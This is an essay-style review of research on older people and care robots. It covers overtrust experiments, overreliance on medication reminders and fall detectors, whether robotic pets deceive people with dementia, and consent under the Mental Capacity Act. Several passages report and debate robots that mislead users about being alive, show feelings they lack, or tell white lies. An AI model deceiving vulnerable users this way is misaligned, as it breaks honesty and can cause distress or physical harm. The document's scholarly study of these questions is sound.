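The best-known evidence that people follow unreliable robots comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead each participant to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). For some participants, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the participant completed a survey and read an article behind a closed door, the team filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a smoke alarm. When the participant came out, the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

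All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The study had 42 volunteers in total, most of them college students, and some took part in tests of more extreme failures. People began to doubt the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

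The result has held up reasonably well. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, ran 112 people through similar evacuations, and about 95% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. It is less clear what this shows about trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the 2016 team considered. Participants may have known that they weren't in danger, or followed the robot to be polite or to finish the experiment. Wagner, one of the researchers on the fire experiment, also argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that people in an emergency are tense and react without considering the robot's performance, whereas people using a healthcare robot are usually calm. This is a good reason not to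 apply the experiment's 100% figure to a robot that reminds people to take their pills at home.

The second experiment, reported in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), took place in a calmer setting. Forty participants, aged 19 to 60, visited a "friend" at home for lunch and found only a robot there. The robot worked properly for some of them, but for the others it carried out their choices incorrectly and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. It then asked everyone to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, for which it gave them the password.

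People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. The experiments with automated advisers found a similar gap between ratings and behaviour. Whether participants could undo the result of a request also affected their willingness to comply.

The team's follow-up paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), analysed how participants explained their behaviour. Twenty-six of the 40 described simply following instructions, and six expressed regret. Eight referred to being in an experiment, but more may have complied for that reason, since nobody asked them directly. Salem and colleagues warn that a malfunctioning robot could repeat a medication reminder and cause a person with dementia to take an overdose. The scenario is plausible, but their participants were all 60 or younger, and the paper doesn't describe a case in which it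 happened.

### Older people and robots that make mistakes

Studies with older people are smaller, and their results conflict. In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) had a robot feed nine residents of an independent living facility (median age 83). After three good attempts, the robot made deliberate mistakes, such as tilting the spoon away from the person's mouth or flinging food at them. The residents' trust in the robot didn't change significantly, while trust fell among ten younger adults at a university. None of the older participants had worked with robots before, and they tended to judge this one on things like cost and ethics.

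With nine people, the study could easily have missed a real drop in trust. It also measured trust with a questionnaire, so it can't show whether the older participants would have followed wrong advice. By contrast, in an experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, older adults' trust fell significantly when a robot made a medication error, however friendly the robot was. The results may differ because people forgive a spilled spoonful more readily than a wrong pill, provided they notice the mistake.

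In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 74 older and 56 younger adults made moral judgements and then saw a language model's counterargument. The older adults tended to reverse their judgements more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .08). Reversing a judgement is also not a mistake if the counterargument is good.

*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas et al., 2025) tested a situation closer to one in a user's home. In the experiment, 176 people watched a video in which a robot announced that it was 4 p.m. and time for the user's medicine. The user remembered the time as 5 p.m. When asked to imagine themselves as the user, 113 participants chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered one.

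Among participants who thought the user had probably made the mistake, 87% followed the robot. But so did 46% of those who blamed the robot, and 34% of those who thought somebody else had changed its settings. In some versions of the video, the robot explained its records in detail. Participants who saw these versions were much less likely to blame the user, but the explanation had no significant effect on which time they chose.

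These viewers were 41 years old on average and had no pill to take. The video also didn't show who was right, so a true overreliance rate can't be calculated from their choices. None of these experiments measured how often people with dementia follow a robot's wrong advice, which is the figure a family or care home would most need.

It may also be sensible for someone with a poor memory to defer to the robot. If a man remembers his medication times correctly 70% of the time and his robot is right 95% of the time, always following the robot would cut his errors from 30 in 100 to 5. He would be much better off, even though his overreliance rate would be 100%. The remaining danger depends on the type of error, since taking a tablet an hour early is often harmless but taking a second dose of a blood thinner may not be.

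*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people rely less blindly on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation, and that explanations help when the advice is easy to check. A robot could therefore ask, "When do you think your next pill is due?" before giving the time. This might work for someone with mild impairment, but to a person with moderate dementia it could feel like a test they keep failing. A labelled pillbox next to the robot would probably help them more, because looking at it takes less effort than remembering.

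### A safety robot that raised confidence

A robot can also affect what people do simply because they expect it to protect them. *Enhancing Self-Efficacy Through Robotic Safety Support in Balance-Challenging Reach Tasks* (Shimotori, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2025) studied a harness that hangs from a ceiling rail, leaves the wearer free to move and slows their descent if it detects a fall. The team randomly assigned 24 healthy adults, with an average age of 29, to reach forward with or without the harness. The targets started at 98% of each person's maximum reach and moved 2 percentage points further after every success.

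Before the harder reaches, people's median confidence in their balance was 1 with the harness and 0 without it, on a scale from −5 to +5. But the harness didn't significantly change how far they could reach or how their weight shifted as they did so.

Even the effect on confidence is uncertain. The difference was barely significant (p = .047), and the 115 ratings compared came from only 24 people, so they were not all independent. The harness group had also practised three controlled falls, which could have raised their confidence.

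Shimotori and colleagues see the extra confidence as a benefit, because fear of falling leads many older people to move less and grow weaker. They may be right, but someone who feels safe in the harness may also behave the same way without it, for example by reaching for a high shelf in a room with no rail. A one-session study of young adults can't show which effect would be larger in older people.

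### When carers check less

Family and staff can also rely on the device too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias and warns that it can lead people to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. A care worker on a night shift, for example, might treat a silent fall detector as proof that everybody is safely in bed.

Some evidence suggests that carers use devices to worry less. Nurses in the hospital alarm study said that alarms gave them a break from constant watching and reassured them in case they had overlooked something. In *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions*, relatives with cameras liked being able to check on the person in seconds. This is a benefit, especially since frequent phone calls can make the person with dementia feel patronised. But neither study measured whether carers visited or looked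 in less often, so the size of any such reduction is unknown.

A rough calculation shows how less checking could delay help after a missed fall. In a hypothetical home, staff look into each room every two hours during an eight-hour night. If falls are spread evenly through the night, a person who falls waits an hour on average. If the home replaces these rounds with a detector, staff reach a detected fall in five minutes, but nobody finds a missed one until morning, an average wait of four hours.

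With 95% detection, the average wait falls from 60 minutes to about 17. With the 53% that the AI system achieved in the Parkinson's study, the wait rises to nearly two hours, and with the 68% it reached after the update, to about 81 minutes. Dropping the rounds shortens the average wait only if the detector catches more than about 77% of falls. If the home kept the rounds, the detector would help at any of these rates.

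Monitoring devices like those in the Japanese nursing homes probably ease the workload partly by letting staff skip some rounds. Before a home drops those rounds, it should know how well its detector works on its own residents. Staff also need a clear warning when the detector loses power or its connection.

### Distrust and disuse

Many older people are wary of robots to begin with. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* notes that older adults often express distrust of new technology, and that disappointed expectations may keep them from using a robot even when it would help. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) reports that older people worry about relying too much on AI agents. Many prefer to start the interaction themselves so that they can decide whether to use the system.

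*Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies*, a 2023 review, found general mistrust of the technology among older people and carers, but in some studies older people considered it safer and more reliable than humans.

This evidence weakens the claim that older people will obey any machine, but it doesn't rule out overreliance. Salem's participants rated a faulty robot poorly and still did what it asked. A woman who tells an interviewer that she would never trust a robot might still take a pill when a robot reminds her to, particularly if she can't remember whether she has already taken it.

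Distrust also causes problems. Malinsky and colleagues note that some people find wearable detectors intrusive, and that nursing home residents may struggle to use or recharge them. A detector that catches 95% of falls when worn would catch only 57% if its owner wore it 60% of the time, and fewer if she tended to take it off at night and then walk to the toilet in the dark.

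## Deception about what the robot is

A robot can work perfectly and still mislead someone about what it is. A resident who thinks a robotic cat is alive may love having it on her lap, but she may also worry that nobody has fed it. Philosophers have argued about this kind of deception for about two decades, but researchers have done much less to find out what people with dementia believe about the robots.

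### How people with dementia respond

Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, reviewed 26 studies in which 558 people with dementia met a total of 21 robots. They sorted the robots' design cues into four groups. Some cues imitate signs of life. The humanoid NAO swayed slightly to look as if it were breathing, and a talking robot called Ryan said it was hungry. Other cues suggest intentions, as when a Joy for All cat rolls onto its back to invite play. Many robots also imitate familiar beings by purring, barking or crying like a baby. The fourth group, which includes stiff movements and visible plastic, can remind people that the robot is a machine.

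The review found six patterns in how people responded:

| What people perceived | Example from the studies |
|---|---|
| A living body | Someone thought that a switched-off robot might be sick |
| An age or gender | Someone guessed that Pepper was 11 or 12 years old |
| Thoughts and feelings | Someone took purring to mean that a worried cat had calmed down |
| A social role | Someone treated a robot as a student and fetched books to discuss with it |
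| A need for care | People asked about feeding a robotic cat or emptying its litter box |
| A machine at some times, a living being at others | Someone recognised a robotic cat as a robot on some days but not on others |

Many of these responses, such as talking to a robot or feeling sorry for it, don't show that the robot deceived anyone. People without dementia talk to objects too, such as their cars. One person with dementia felt sorry for a robotic cat with "two broken legs" but added, "Good job it's not real!"

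A person's belief about what the robot is can also change from day to day. The last example in the table comes from a Swedish study of four people with severe dementia, in which the robotic cat's purring and breathing influenced whether one participant took it for a real cat. In another study, caregivers said that most residents understood their robotic pet wasn't a real animal, but that these residents often changed their minds when it moved. A care home therefore can't rely on asking a resident only once whether she knows the cat is a robot.

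Many of the robots resemble babies or young animals, with large eyes, round faces and oversized heads. These features, which psychologists call baby schema, make people want to look after whatever has them. Wang and colleagues suggest that this urge could override a person's knowledge that the robot is a machine. If so, cuteness would be a "dark pattern", a design that steers people's behaviour without their full awareness.

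The most striking evidence for this idea involves Hiro, a soft robot that cries like a baby. When it cried, a woman with severe dementia repeatedly touched its crotch and tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy. Someone else took the crying for hunger and said, "I can't breastfeed him." But staff had introduced Hiro as if it were a human baby, so the study can't show whether the design or the introduction produced the belief. People may also want to look after something without believing that it is alive. Wang and colleagues present the links between particular cues and false beliefs as hypotheses. An experiment could test one of them by introducing the same robot in the same way, with and without the cry.

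Only seven of the 26 studies describe how staff or researchers introduced the robot. In four, they clearly identified it as a robot. Of the other three, one is the Hiro study, and the review classes the remaining two as neutral. "Neutral" seems generous for one of these, in which staff introduced a robot called Sanne as a cat six times, as a floor cleaner seven times and as "it" five times.

Thirteen studies describe what staff, relatives or researchers said about the robot during the sessions. Eight contain truthful explanations and five contain remarks that kept up the illusion, with three in both groups. In a Canadian hospital, for example, a staff member told a patient called Max that PARO was a social robot with sensors in its whiskers, but staff also told him that PARO seemed to like him.

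None of the 26 studies reported debriefing participants afterwards about what was real. Some may have done so without mentioning it, but a single explanation would do little for a person who soon forgot it.

The review doesn't show how common false beliefs are. Most of its evidence comes from what researchers and carers noticed, not from people with dementia describing their own experience. Only 14 studies reported how severe the participants' dementia was, and 57% of those participants had mild dementia. Several studies suggest that people in the later stages are more easily deceived by robots, so the review may understate the risk of deception.

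### When a false belief causes harm

In a study of 12 people who had a robotic cat for three months, some took its meowing as a request for something and became distressed when they couldn't work out how to help. In another case, a man thought a robotic pet was in pain when it meowed or rolled onto its back, so he asked it what was wrong and tried to help it sit up. The designers had meant the roll as an invitation to play.

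A false belief about what a robot is can also put someone in physical danger. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) analyses interviews with 22 care workers and managers from eight Irish nursing homes. One interviewee described a resident who kept getting up to fetch milk from the kitchen for her robotic pet. She couldn't walk there safely by herself, and she became irritated when staff stopped her.

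Robotic pets can also frighten people when their batteries run out. In AusDoc's *Are we deliberately deceiving patients?*, the researcher Wei Qi Koh says some people have thought a pet with a flat battery was dead.

These are individual cases, and nobody knows how common they are. They suggest that a robot that seems to need something is riskier than one that only seems alive, since a resident who believes a contented cat is asleep on her lap has no reason to get up.

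### What counts as deception

Philosophers disagree about whether cases like these are deception. One patient in the Canadian hospital study is a useful test case. The patient called PARO a friendly little seal and told it, "I love you," but also remarked, while scratching its tummy, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet."

Some definitions of deception focus on the robot's signals. Matthias's *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015) is concerned with the gap between what users think a robot can do and what it can do. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), report that Matthias sees "a kind of deception" in any robot that appears to have mental or emotional abilities it lacks. PARO coos and looks at people as if it were fond of them, so by this definition it deceives patients even if they know it is a machine. But it would also deceive the engineer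 who built it, so the definition is too broad to identify who needs protection.

Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* sets more conditions for deception. The robot must use a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of that signal, and this must serve an ulterior purpose of the robot or a third party. The paper also separates three things a robot might mislead people about: the outside world, an ability or feeling it lacks, and an ability it has but hides, as when it looks away while a concealed camera keeps filming.

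PARO seems to show a fondness that it doesn't feel, but Danaher argues that such displays usually aren't deceptive. Nobody can inspect another person's feelings directly, so people judge affection by behaviour, and he thinks they should judge robots in the same way. In his view, a robot that consistently behaved like a friend in every respect could be a genuine friend. One that shows only a little affection has an incomplete form of it rather than a false one, so by this reasoning PARO doesn't deceive the patient.

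Danaher's argument is hard to accept for a robotic seal, because its makers know why it coos and don't have to guess at its feelings from its behaviour. He does tell people to check whether a robot's behaviour is consistent and complete before drawing conclusions, but a person with dementia may not remember enough of that behaviour to check. The review by Wang and colleagues mainly adopts his definition of deception, but he wouldn't consider most of the lifelike cues in their list deceptive.

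Sharkey and Sharkey count a user's false belief about a robot as deception, even if nobody intended it. They compare robots to the baby dolls that some care homes give to people with dementia. The dolls were designed as toys, but some people take them for real babies and give up their own beds for the dolls to sleep in.

On this definition, the patient's "I love you" doesn't show whether the patient was deceived, because people can love things that they know can't love them back. Max's case is clearer. When PARO cooed and looked at him, he cheered and said, "Yes, you like me." If he meant it, PARO deceived him. Sorell and Draper, whom the Sharkeys criticise, would probably not call either case deception. They count a robot as deceptive only if it is designed to make people believe it is a real human or animal, and a person who mentions the batteries presumably doesn't believe that.

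Coeckelbergh (2018), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, doubts that "deception" is a helpful word here. He compares a social robot to a magic act that the designer, the user and the machine perform together. On this view, the patient takes part in the performance and is not just its victim, and the performance should be judged by whether taking part is good for them. The comparison also usefully includes the staff, whose remarks to Max were part of the act.

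Coeckelbergh also wants to judge the performance without asking what the robot really is, which seems to leave out something important. The Irish resident risked a fall to bring milk to a robot cat, and it is difficult to explain what went wrong without mentioning that the cat can't drink.

Wang and colleagues base their proposed definition on dual-process theory in psychology. Fast, automatic thinking (Type 1) responds to a robot's purr much as it would to a real cat's. Slower, deliberate thinking (Type 2) can then correct this first impression. Deception becomes a problem when the correction doesn't happen and the person doesn't know that they are pretending. The remark about batteries suggests that the patient could make the correction, so they probably weren't deceived by PARO at that moment, though they might have been an hour later.

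This definition fits the evidence of shifting beliefs better than the others. It is harder to apply, because an observer can't see whether the correction took place, and a person with severe dementia may not be able to say. A care home could reasonably combine it with the Sharkeys' approach by asking what each resident currently seems to believe and how that belief is affecting her.

### The case against robot companions

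Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In The Hands Of Machines*, argue that using robots for emotional care is unethical even if it makes people happy. Their argument has five steps:

1. Robots can't really love anyone or be anyone's friend, and this won't change in the foreseeable future.
2. When people feel that a robot cares for them and benefit from this feeling, it is because they hold a false belief about the robot. The belief may be unconscious.
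3. Such a false belief is bad for the person who holds it.
4. A robot that makes people happy only by deceiving them therefore doesn't improve their lives, and in fact harms them.
5. Intending to deceive people, even for their own benefit, treats them as objects to manipulate. It is therefore wrong to want robots in these roles.

Sparrow and Sparrow support the first step by describing what care involves. A friend who cries with someone in pain does so partly because they too can suffer and will die. A robot doesn't share these weaknesses, so it can't respond as the friend does. They accept that replacing human relationships would presumably be fine if robots became capable of real friendship.

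Sparrow and Sparrow give two reasons for the third step. The first is that people have a duty to see the world as it is, though failing in it is only a minor fault. The second, more important reason is that most people want to have friends, not merely to believe that they have them. Sparrow and Sparrow borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick about a machine that offers a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people wouldn't give up their real life for it.

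The second step is probably the weakest, because some people enjoy a robot while knowing what it is. In one of the reviewed studies, people with mild dementia chose to think of PARO as a real seal although they knew it was a robot. In another, some residents decided for themselves whether to play along with the idea that Sanne was a cat or acknowledge that it was a machine.

Sparrow and Sparrow anticipate this reply in a footnote. They allow that people without delusions may enjoy a robot, but compare the pleasure to having an interesting view from the window, which is nice to have but a poor substitute for human contact. They also wrote that no robot at the time could simulate emotion well enough to interest a normal adult for more than a few hours. That claim now looks wrong, since Anthony Niemiec has had his ElliQ for about four years, although long use doesn't show that he is much better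 off.

In the Australian trial, a plush seal did nearly as well as PARO, which also suggests that some of the comfort doesn't depend on lifelike behaviour. But people can believe a toy is alive too, as some do with the baby dolls.

The third step looks weaker when a person has advanced dementia, because someone who can no longer tell a robot from a cat can hardly have a duty to do so. Nozick's machine also tests what people want when they understand both options. A man who becomes frightened every evening mainly wants the fear to stop, and the robot cat gives him real relief. Sparrow and Sparrow could answer that his earlier wishes still matter, and that he might have hated the idea of being fooled by a toy.

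Relief alone is still a weak justification for the deception, given how uncertain the trial results are. A favourite song might calm the same man without giving him any false beliefs.

The fifth step depends on an intention to deceive. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, PARO's manufacturers wanted it to remind people of a pet, not to convince them it was a seal. The accusation of deception fits better when staff present a robot as a baby.

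Sparrow and Sparrow suggest a practical test in which a representative group of older people would spend time hearing from roboticists and their critics, then vote on whether they wanted robots in these roles. The organisers should ask them to compare robots with realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer, rather than with nothing. This is a fair demand, but people with moderate or severe dementia would struggle to take part, so others would largely be deciding for them.

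Robert Sparrow's later paper, *Robots in aged care*, relies less on false belief. It argues that welfare includes respect and recognition from other people, which robots can't provide however happy they make someone. It accepts that there is a case for robots where the people receiving care have chosen them. The reply about willing pretence doesn't answer this version of the argument, since a person can know that PARO is a machine and still lack human recognition. But the argument is mainly an objection to replacing people with robots, so it has less force against a robotic cat in a home that keeps all its staff.

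### Untruths in ordinary dementia care

Carers misled people with dementia long before they had robots. *Key Dimensions of Therapeutic Lies in Dementia Care* (Mills, Jackman and colleagues, 2019) cites research suggesting that lies and deception are common in dementia care. *Grief, Trauma and Mistaken Identity* gives the usual defence, that deception can be acceptable if the truth would cause avoidable harm or if an untruth allows the person some good they couldn't otherwise have.

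In *A Tangled Web* (2021), Dresser accepts that carers can sometimes justify a benevolent deception, but thinks there are often more respectful and less risky ways to help. Wang and colleagues describe Dresser's scale of untruths. At the mild end, a carer distracts the person, changes the subject or goes along with a belief the person already holds. At the other end are false claims and outright lies, which are a last resort to protect someone from physical or psychological harm.

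Carers' remarks about robots range from gentle changes of subject to outright lies. When a woman with dementia asked whether PARO was a seal, a relative gently changed the subject by asking where she thought it came from, and she guessed somewhere cold. In another study, carers told people that the robotic cat was waiting for them, to get them out of bed in the morning. This was false, and a late breakfast is unlikely to be the kind of harm that Dresser has in mind. The request to look after "this baby", meaning the robot Hiro, was an outright lie.

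A robot's own signals don't fit the scale so well. Wang and colleagues mention a man who told his wife he was going shopping because she became upset whenever he said goodbye. He chose that lie for her and could drop it if it stopped helping, whereas a robotic cat meows at everyone, including residents who find it distressing. Human carers are sometimes justified in lying, but that doesn't justify a device that gives the same false impression all day.

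A talking robot could in principle choose when to deceive. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, ask whether robots should tell white lies, as human carers do, to limit emotional distress. Suppose a widow asks a robot when her husband will be home. A good carer would notice whether she was frightened or just making conversation, and might know that she likes to talk about their wedding. A robot that has trouble hearing her correctly would struggle to judge whether a lie is necessary. Inviting her to talk about her husband would be safer and wouldn't require a lie.

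The public seems to accept some lies from robots. Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie?* describes a survey in which people approved of a robot lying about the outside world to spare someone pain, but not of a robot lying about its own abilities. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, about half the participants thought it unjustifiable for a robot to suggest an ability or feeling that it lacked, and most thought it unjustifiable for a cleaning robot to film secretly. They were judging imagined scenarios and might feel differently about a real robotic cat used by their own parent.

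### Why care staff worry less

The Irish care workers and managers were much less troubled by deception than the philosophers were. Most supported going along with a resident who believed the pet was real. One said staff would ask a resident whether the "little kitten" was all right in its basket. The workers and managers generally saw a realistic appearance as an advantage because it helped residents accept the robot. Those who had used robotic pets reported no concerns about residents treating the pets as real.

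Staff had practical reasons to talk about a robot cat as if it were alive. One resident with very little language might not answer other questions, but she would reply when staff asked how her cat was feeling. It would be unkind to insist that the cat was a robot if that ended one of her few conversations.

A few interviewees disagreed. One care worker feared that a resident who mistook the pet for a real animal would become upset when it never ate or drank, and wanted staff to introduce it as a robot. The resident who went to fetch milk shows that this worry was reasonable.

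Koh and colleagues conclude that ethicists have put too much emphasis on deception, but their interviews give only limited support for that conclusion. Only seven of the 22 people they interviewed had used a robotic pet with residents, and the others had watched a five-minute video. The study didn't interview any residents, and staff aren't neutral judges because calmer residents make their work easier.

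### Hidden human operators

A hidden operator creates the opposite false belief, that the user is alone with a machine. In Danaher's terms, the robot is hiding an ability it has. He suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. Those motives may be harmless, as when a therapist wants to start a conversation, but the user can't judge them without knowing that somebody is there.

Human operators controlled the robots in three of the 26 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed. Two of these used an avatar robot called Telenoid. In one, staff showed five women with severe dementia a picture of the robot and explained that somebody would talk through it, then explained this again just before the session. In the other, the speakers often used a voice changer to sound more like a child. Participants in both studies were talking with a real person, but the review describes only the first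 group as having been told so.

*What helps, what hinders?* (Wasic, Erzgräber and colleagues, 2024) describes a German project that changed its approach after discussing deception. A robot about 1.8 metres tall, shaped like a board-game pawn, helped with group therapy for care home residents with dementia. In its first trial, engineers controlled it from outside the room, so it appeared to act by itself. A focus group of therapists, care staff, researchers and a resident with dementia considered this deceptive, although they understood why it was useful for the project. They wanted residents to be able to see that a person was in control.

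From the second trial onwards, the therapists used a tablet to operate the robot from inside the room. This was more honest, but the tablet distracted them too much from the residents. The group later asked for simpler and partly automatic controls.

The group also objected to the robot showing feelings. After reading out a news story, it would make a comment such as "That sounds sad", which often didn't suit the story. The residents didn't react to these comments. The team replaced them with "What do you think of that?", and a therapist then led the discussion. Removing the false signal seems to have done no harm in this case. But only one resident attended each of the focus group's four meetings, so the project can't show what most people with dementia think about hidden operators.

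### Keeping the machine visible

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council has a principle that robots shouldn't exploit vulnerable users through deceptive design, and that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that designers deliberately keep some machine-like features. Coeckelbergh describes an "ethics of honesty" in which the designer, like a magician, creates an illusion but makes sure the audience knows it is a trick.

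An obviously artificial body gives only weak protection against false beliefs. Pepper is made of hard materials, yet a resident called the robot "saggy" when it was in sleep mode. People also asked what NAO eats. And if some people take a motionless doll for a baby, visible plastic won't prevent all of them. A less realistic robot may also be less appealing, if the Irish staff are right about why residents accept robotic pets.

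Several of the cases of distress began when people took a sound or movement, such as a meow, a cry or a roll onto the back, as a sign of need. A manufacturer could make a smaller change by removing these signals and keeping the purr, which people tend to hear as calm. A trial could then compare the same robot cat with and without its meow.

A robotic pet that stops when its battery runs out could scare a resident who thinks it is alive. Making it snore when its charge is low might prevent the scare but would strengthen the illusion. A spoken battery warning would be honest but could also alarm the resident. It would be simpler for staff to change the batteries on a fixed day, out of the resident's sight.

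What staff say probably matters as much as the robot's design. Wang and colleagues recommend checking how the person is that day and mentioning some of the robot's functions, such as the sensors in its whiskers, without getting too technical. They also advise carers to go along with a false belief the person already holds, but not to encourage it. If a resident asks whether the cat is hungry, for example, a nurse could truthfully say that it never needs feeding, which gives the resident no reason to go looking for milk.

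## Consent, refusal and privacy when a user has dementia

A person can know that a robot is a machine without having agreed to live with it. A man may understand that the doll on his sofa runs on batteries but not realise that it sends what he says about his pain to a welfare worker. If he has dementia, it can be hard to tell whether he has agreed to this, or whether he is able to agree.

### One test, three decisions

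In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test for whether somebody can make a decision. People lack capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. This information includes the foreseeable consequences of saying yes, saying no and not deciding.

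The test applies to one decision at one time, so a diagnosis of dementia doesn't by itself show that a person lacks capacity. The Act presumes that people have capacity, and others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before concluding that they can't. The person needs to remember the information only long enough to decide, according to the official notes on the Act, and blinking for yes or no counts as communication. An unwise choice doesn't prove incapacity either, so a man who understands that he could lie on the floor all night can still refuse a fall detector.

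Suppose a woman with moderate dementia has to decide whether to stroke a robotic seal, whether to have a camera in her bedroom, and whether to let a talking doll send recordings to a care service.

| What she has to do | Stroke the seal | Accept the camera | Let the doll send recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | It is soft, it moves, and she can stop | Someone may see her in bed or undressing | Her words leave the room, and a stranger may hear them |
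| Retain | What the seal is like, for a few seconds | What the camera shows, for a short conversation | The link between the doll now and the listener later |
| Use or weigh | Whether she likes it | Her privacy against quicker help after a fall | Help with her pain against what else the recordings might reveal |
| Communicate | Reach out or turn away | Say or signal yes or no | Say or signal yes or no |

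She would probably pass the test for the seal, since she can learn nearly everything she needs to know from holding it in her lap. She might pass the test for the camera if someone showed her the picture it takes of her bed and asked her while she was looking at it. The decision about the recordings is much harder, because she has to foresee what a listener might do. If she mentions leaving the stove on, for example, the care service might suggest that she move into a care home. If she answers every explanation with "But she's only a little girl", she hasn't understood who is listening and fails the test for that decision.

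*Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* (Largent, Morain and Karlawish, 2026), an American guide, advises researchers never to end a sentence with "capacity", so "She lacks capacity" should become "She lacks capacity to consent to this trial". Being this specific would also help with talking dolls, which combine cuddling, conversation and data sharing. A woman who says yes to the doll may have agreed only to the cuddling, so the data sharing should stay off until somebody has asked about it separately.

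It is not always clear who should judge whether a user with dementia can consent. According to *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, friends and family can assess capacity for straightforward daily matters, while harder decisions may need a professional. A daughter can judge whether her mother wants to stroke a robot seal, but she is less well placed to judge her mother's consent to sharing recordings with the care service if she wants them shared herself.

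### Why a signature stops working

Hung, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, write that conventional research consent is typically given once, at the start of a study. A robot can stay long after people have forgotten the consent form. Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, reviewed 39 studies of robots in real homes, where the robots stayed for between two days and four years.

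Someone with mild cognitive impairment might understand on Monday that the doll shares recordings and forget by Friday. Her consent was valid when she gave it, but she can't withdraw it if she no longer knows about it. After a few years, she might not understand the arrangement even if someone explains it again.

The robot can also change after someone has consented to its use. If a software update added ChatGPT or the sharing of health recordings to an older Hyodol doll already in someone's home, whoever signed the original consent would have agreed to a device without those features.

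For long studies where participants are likely to decline, Largent and colleagues suggest watching for changes, such as new difficulty completing the study's tasks, and assessing capacity when these appear, rather than retesting on a schedule. This still takes skill, and *Determining capacity of people with dementia to take part in research*, a survey of researchers, reports that respondents found capacity that fluctuates during a study difficult to manage, both practically and ethically. Research teams meet their participants, but a company that has sold a doll may see only usage records. It would therefore be safer for the company to ask for consent again whenever an update adds a sensor or a new recipient of data, and to leave the new function off until it gets an answer.

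The old signature keeps some value as evidence of what the person wanted when they could still explain it.

### Process consent

Dewing (2008), in *Process Consent and Research with Older Persons Living with Dementia*, proposes replacing the single signature with repeated checks. The method has five parts:

1. The researcher gets permission from staff or relatives to approach the person, and learns how the person looks and behaves when they are well. This permission isn't consent on the person's behalf.
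2. The researcher establishes whether the person has legal capacity and, if not, which choices they can still make.
3. The researcher explains the study in whatever form suits the person, such as single words, pictures or objects, and looks for an initial yes or no.
4. The researcher checks again on every occasion, and during it, sometimes with an independent observer.
5. The researcher tells staff about any concerns and helps the person return to their usual routine.

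Dewing let participants in a filmed study of wandering handle the video camera. Other teams have adapted the method to monitoring devices. *Participatory Research to Design a Novel Telehealth System*, a 2013 project on night-time support at home, used it to plan daily or weekly consent checks. *Moving beyond 'safety' versus 'autonomy'*, a 2019 study of monitoring in dementia care homes, used it because staff and relatives advised that the vast majority of residents couldn't give informed written consent.

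Dewing accepts that a person who lacks capacity is not giving informed consent. The researcher pays more attention to how taking part feels to the person than to whether they remember the facts and appreciate the consequences. This approach suits a robotic seal very well but suits recordings badly, because the person feels nothing when a sound file is sent to a care service. A woman can be visibly happy with her doll every day for a year without giving any indication of what she thinks about the data it collects.

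The method also needs a skilled person who keeps coming back. Hung and colleagues left a PARO robot in a Canadian care home after their project ended, and later found that residents had it without supervision. They saw no safety problem, but without supervision there is nobody to notice when a resident has had enough.

### Reading a yes and a no

Assent is an affirmative agreement from someone who may lack the capacity to consent. Largent and colleagues expect the person to understand at least a little of what they are agreeing to. Dissent is an objection, in words or behaviour, and the person needs no reason for it or understanding of the study. In their view, assent alone can't authorise enrolment in a study, but sustained dissent should usually prevent it, even if a relative has consented.

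English law gives dissent similar weight in research. Under the Act, researchers may not do anything to which a participant who lacks capacity "appears to object", except to protect the person from harm or to reduce pain or discomfort. If the person shows in any way that they want to leave the study, the researchers must withdraw them without delay.

The Act's general rules for care are weaker than its rules for research. A carer deciding what is in a person's best interests must consider their present feelings alongside their past wishes, their values and other people's views. The care rules limit the use of force, but they don't make an apparent objection decisive, as the research rules do. A resident who pushes away PARO, a robotic seal, during a trial therefore has clearer protection than one who does so after the trial ends. Care homes could apply the research rule to companion robots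 with almost no downside, since nobody needs one urgently.

In practice, staff have to interpret small signs. Hung and colleagues describe a resident they call Mr Lee, who had advanced dementia, couldn't sign a form and had no family to decide for him. A care aide noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when others played with LOVOT, a wheeled companion robot, and argued that he should have a turn. During the sessions, staff and researchers watched for signs such as turning away.

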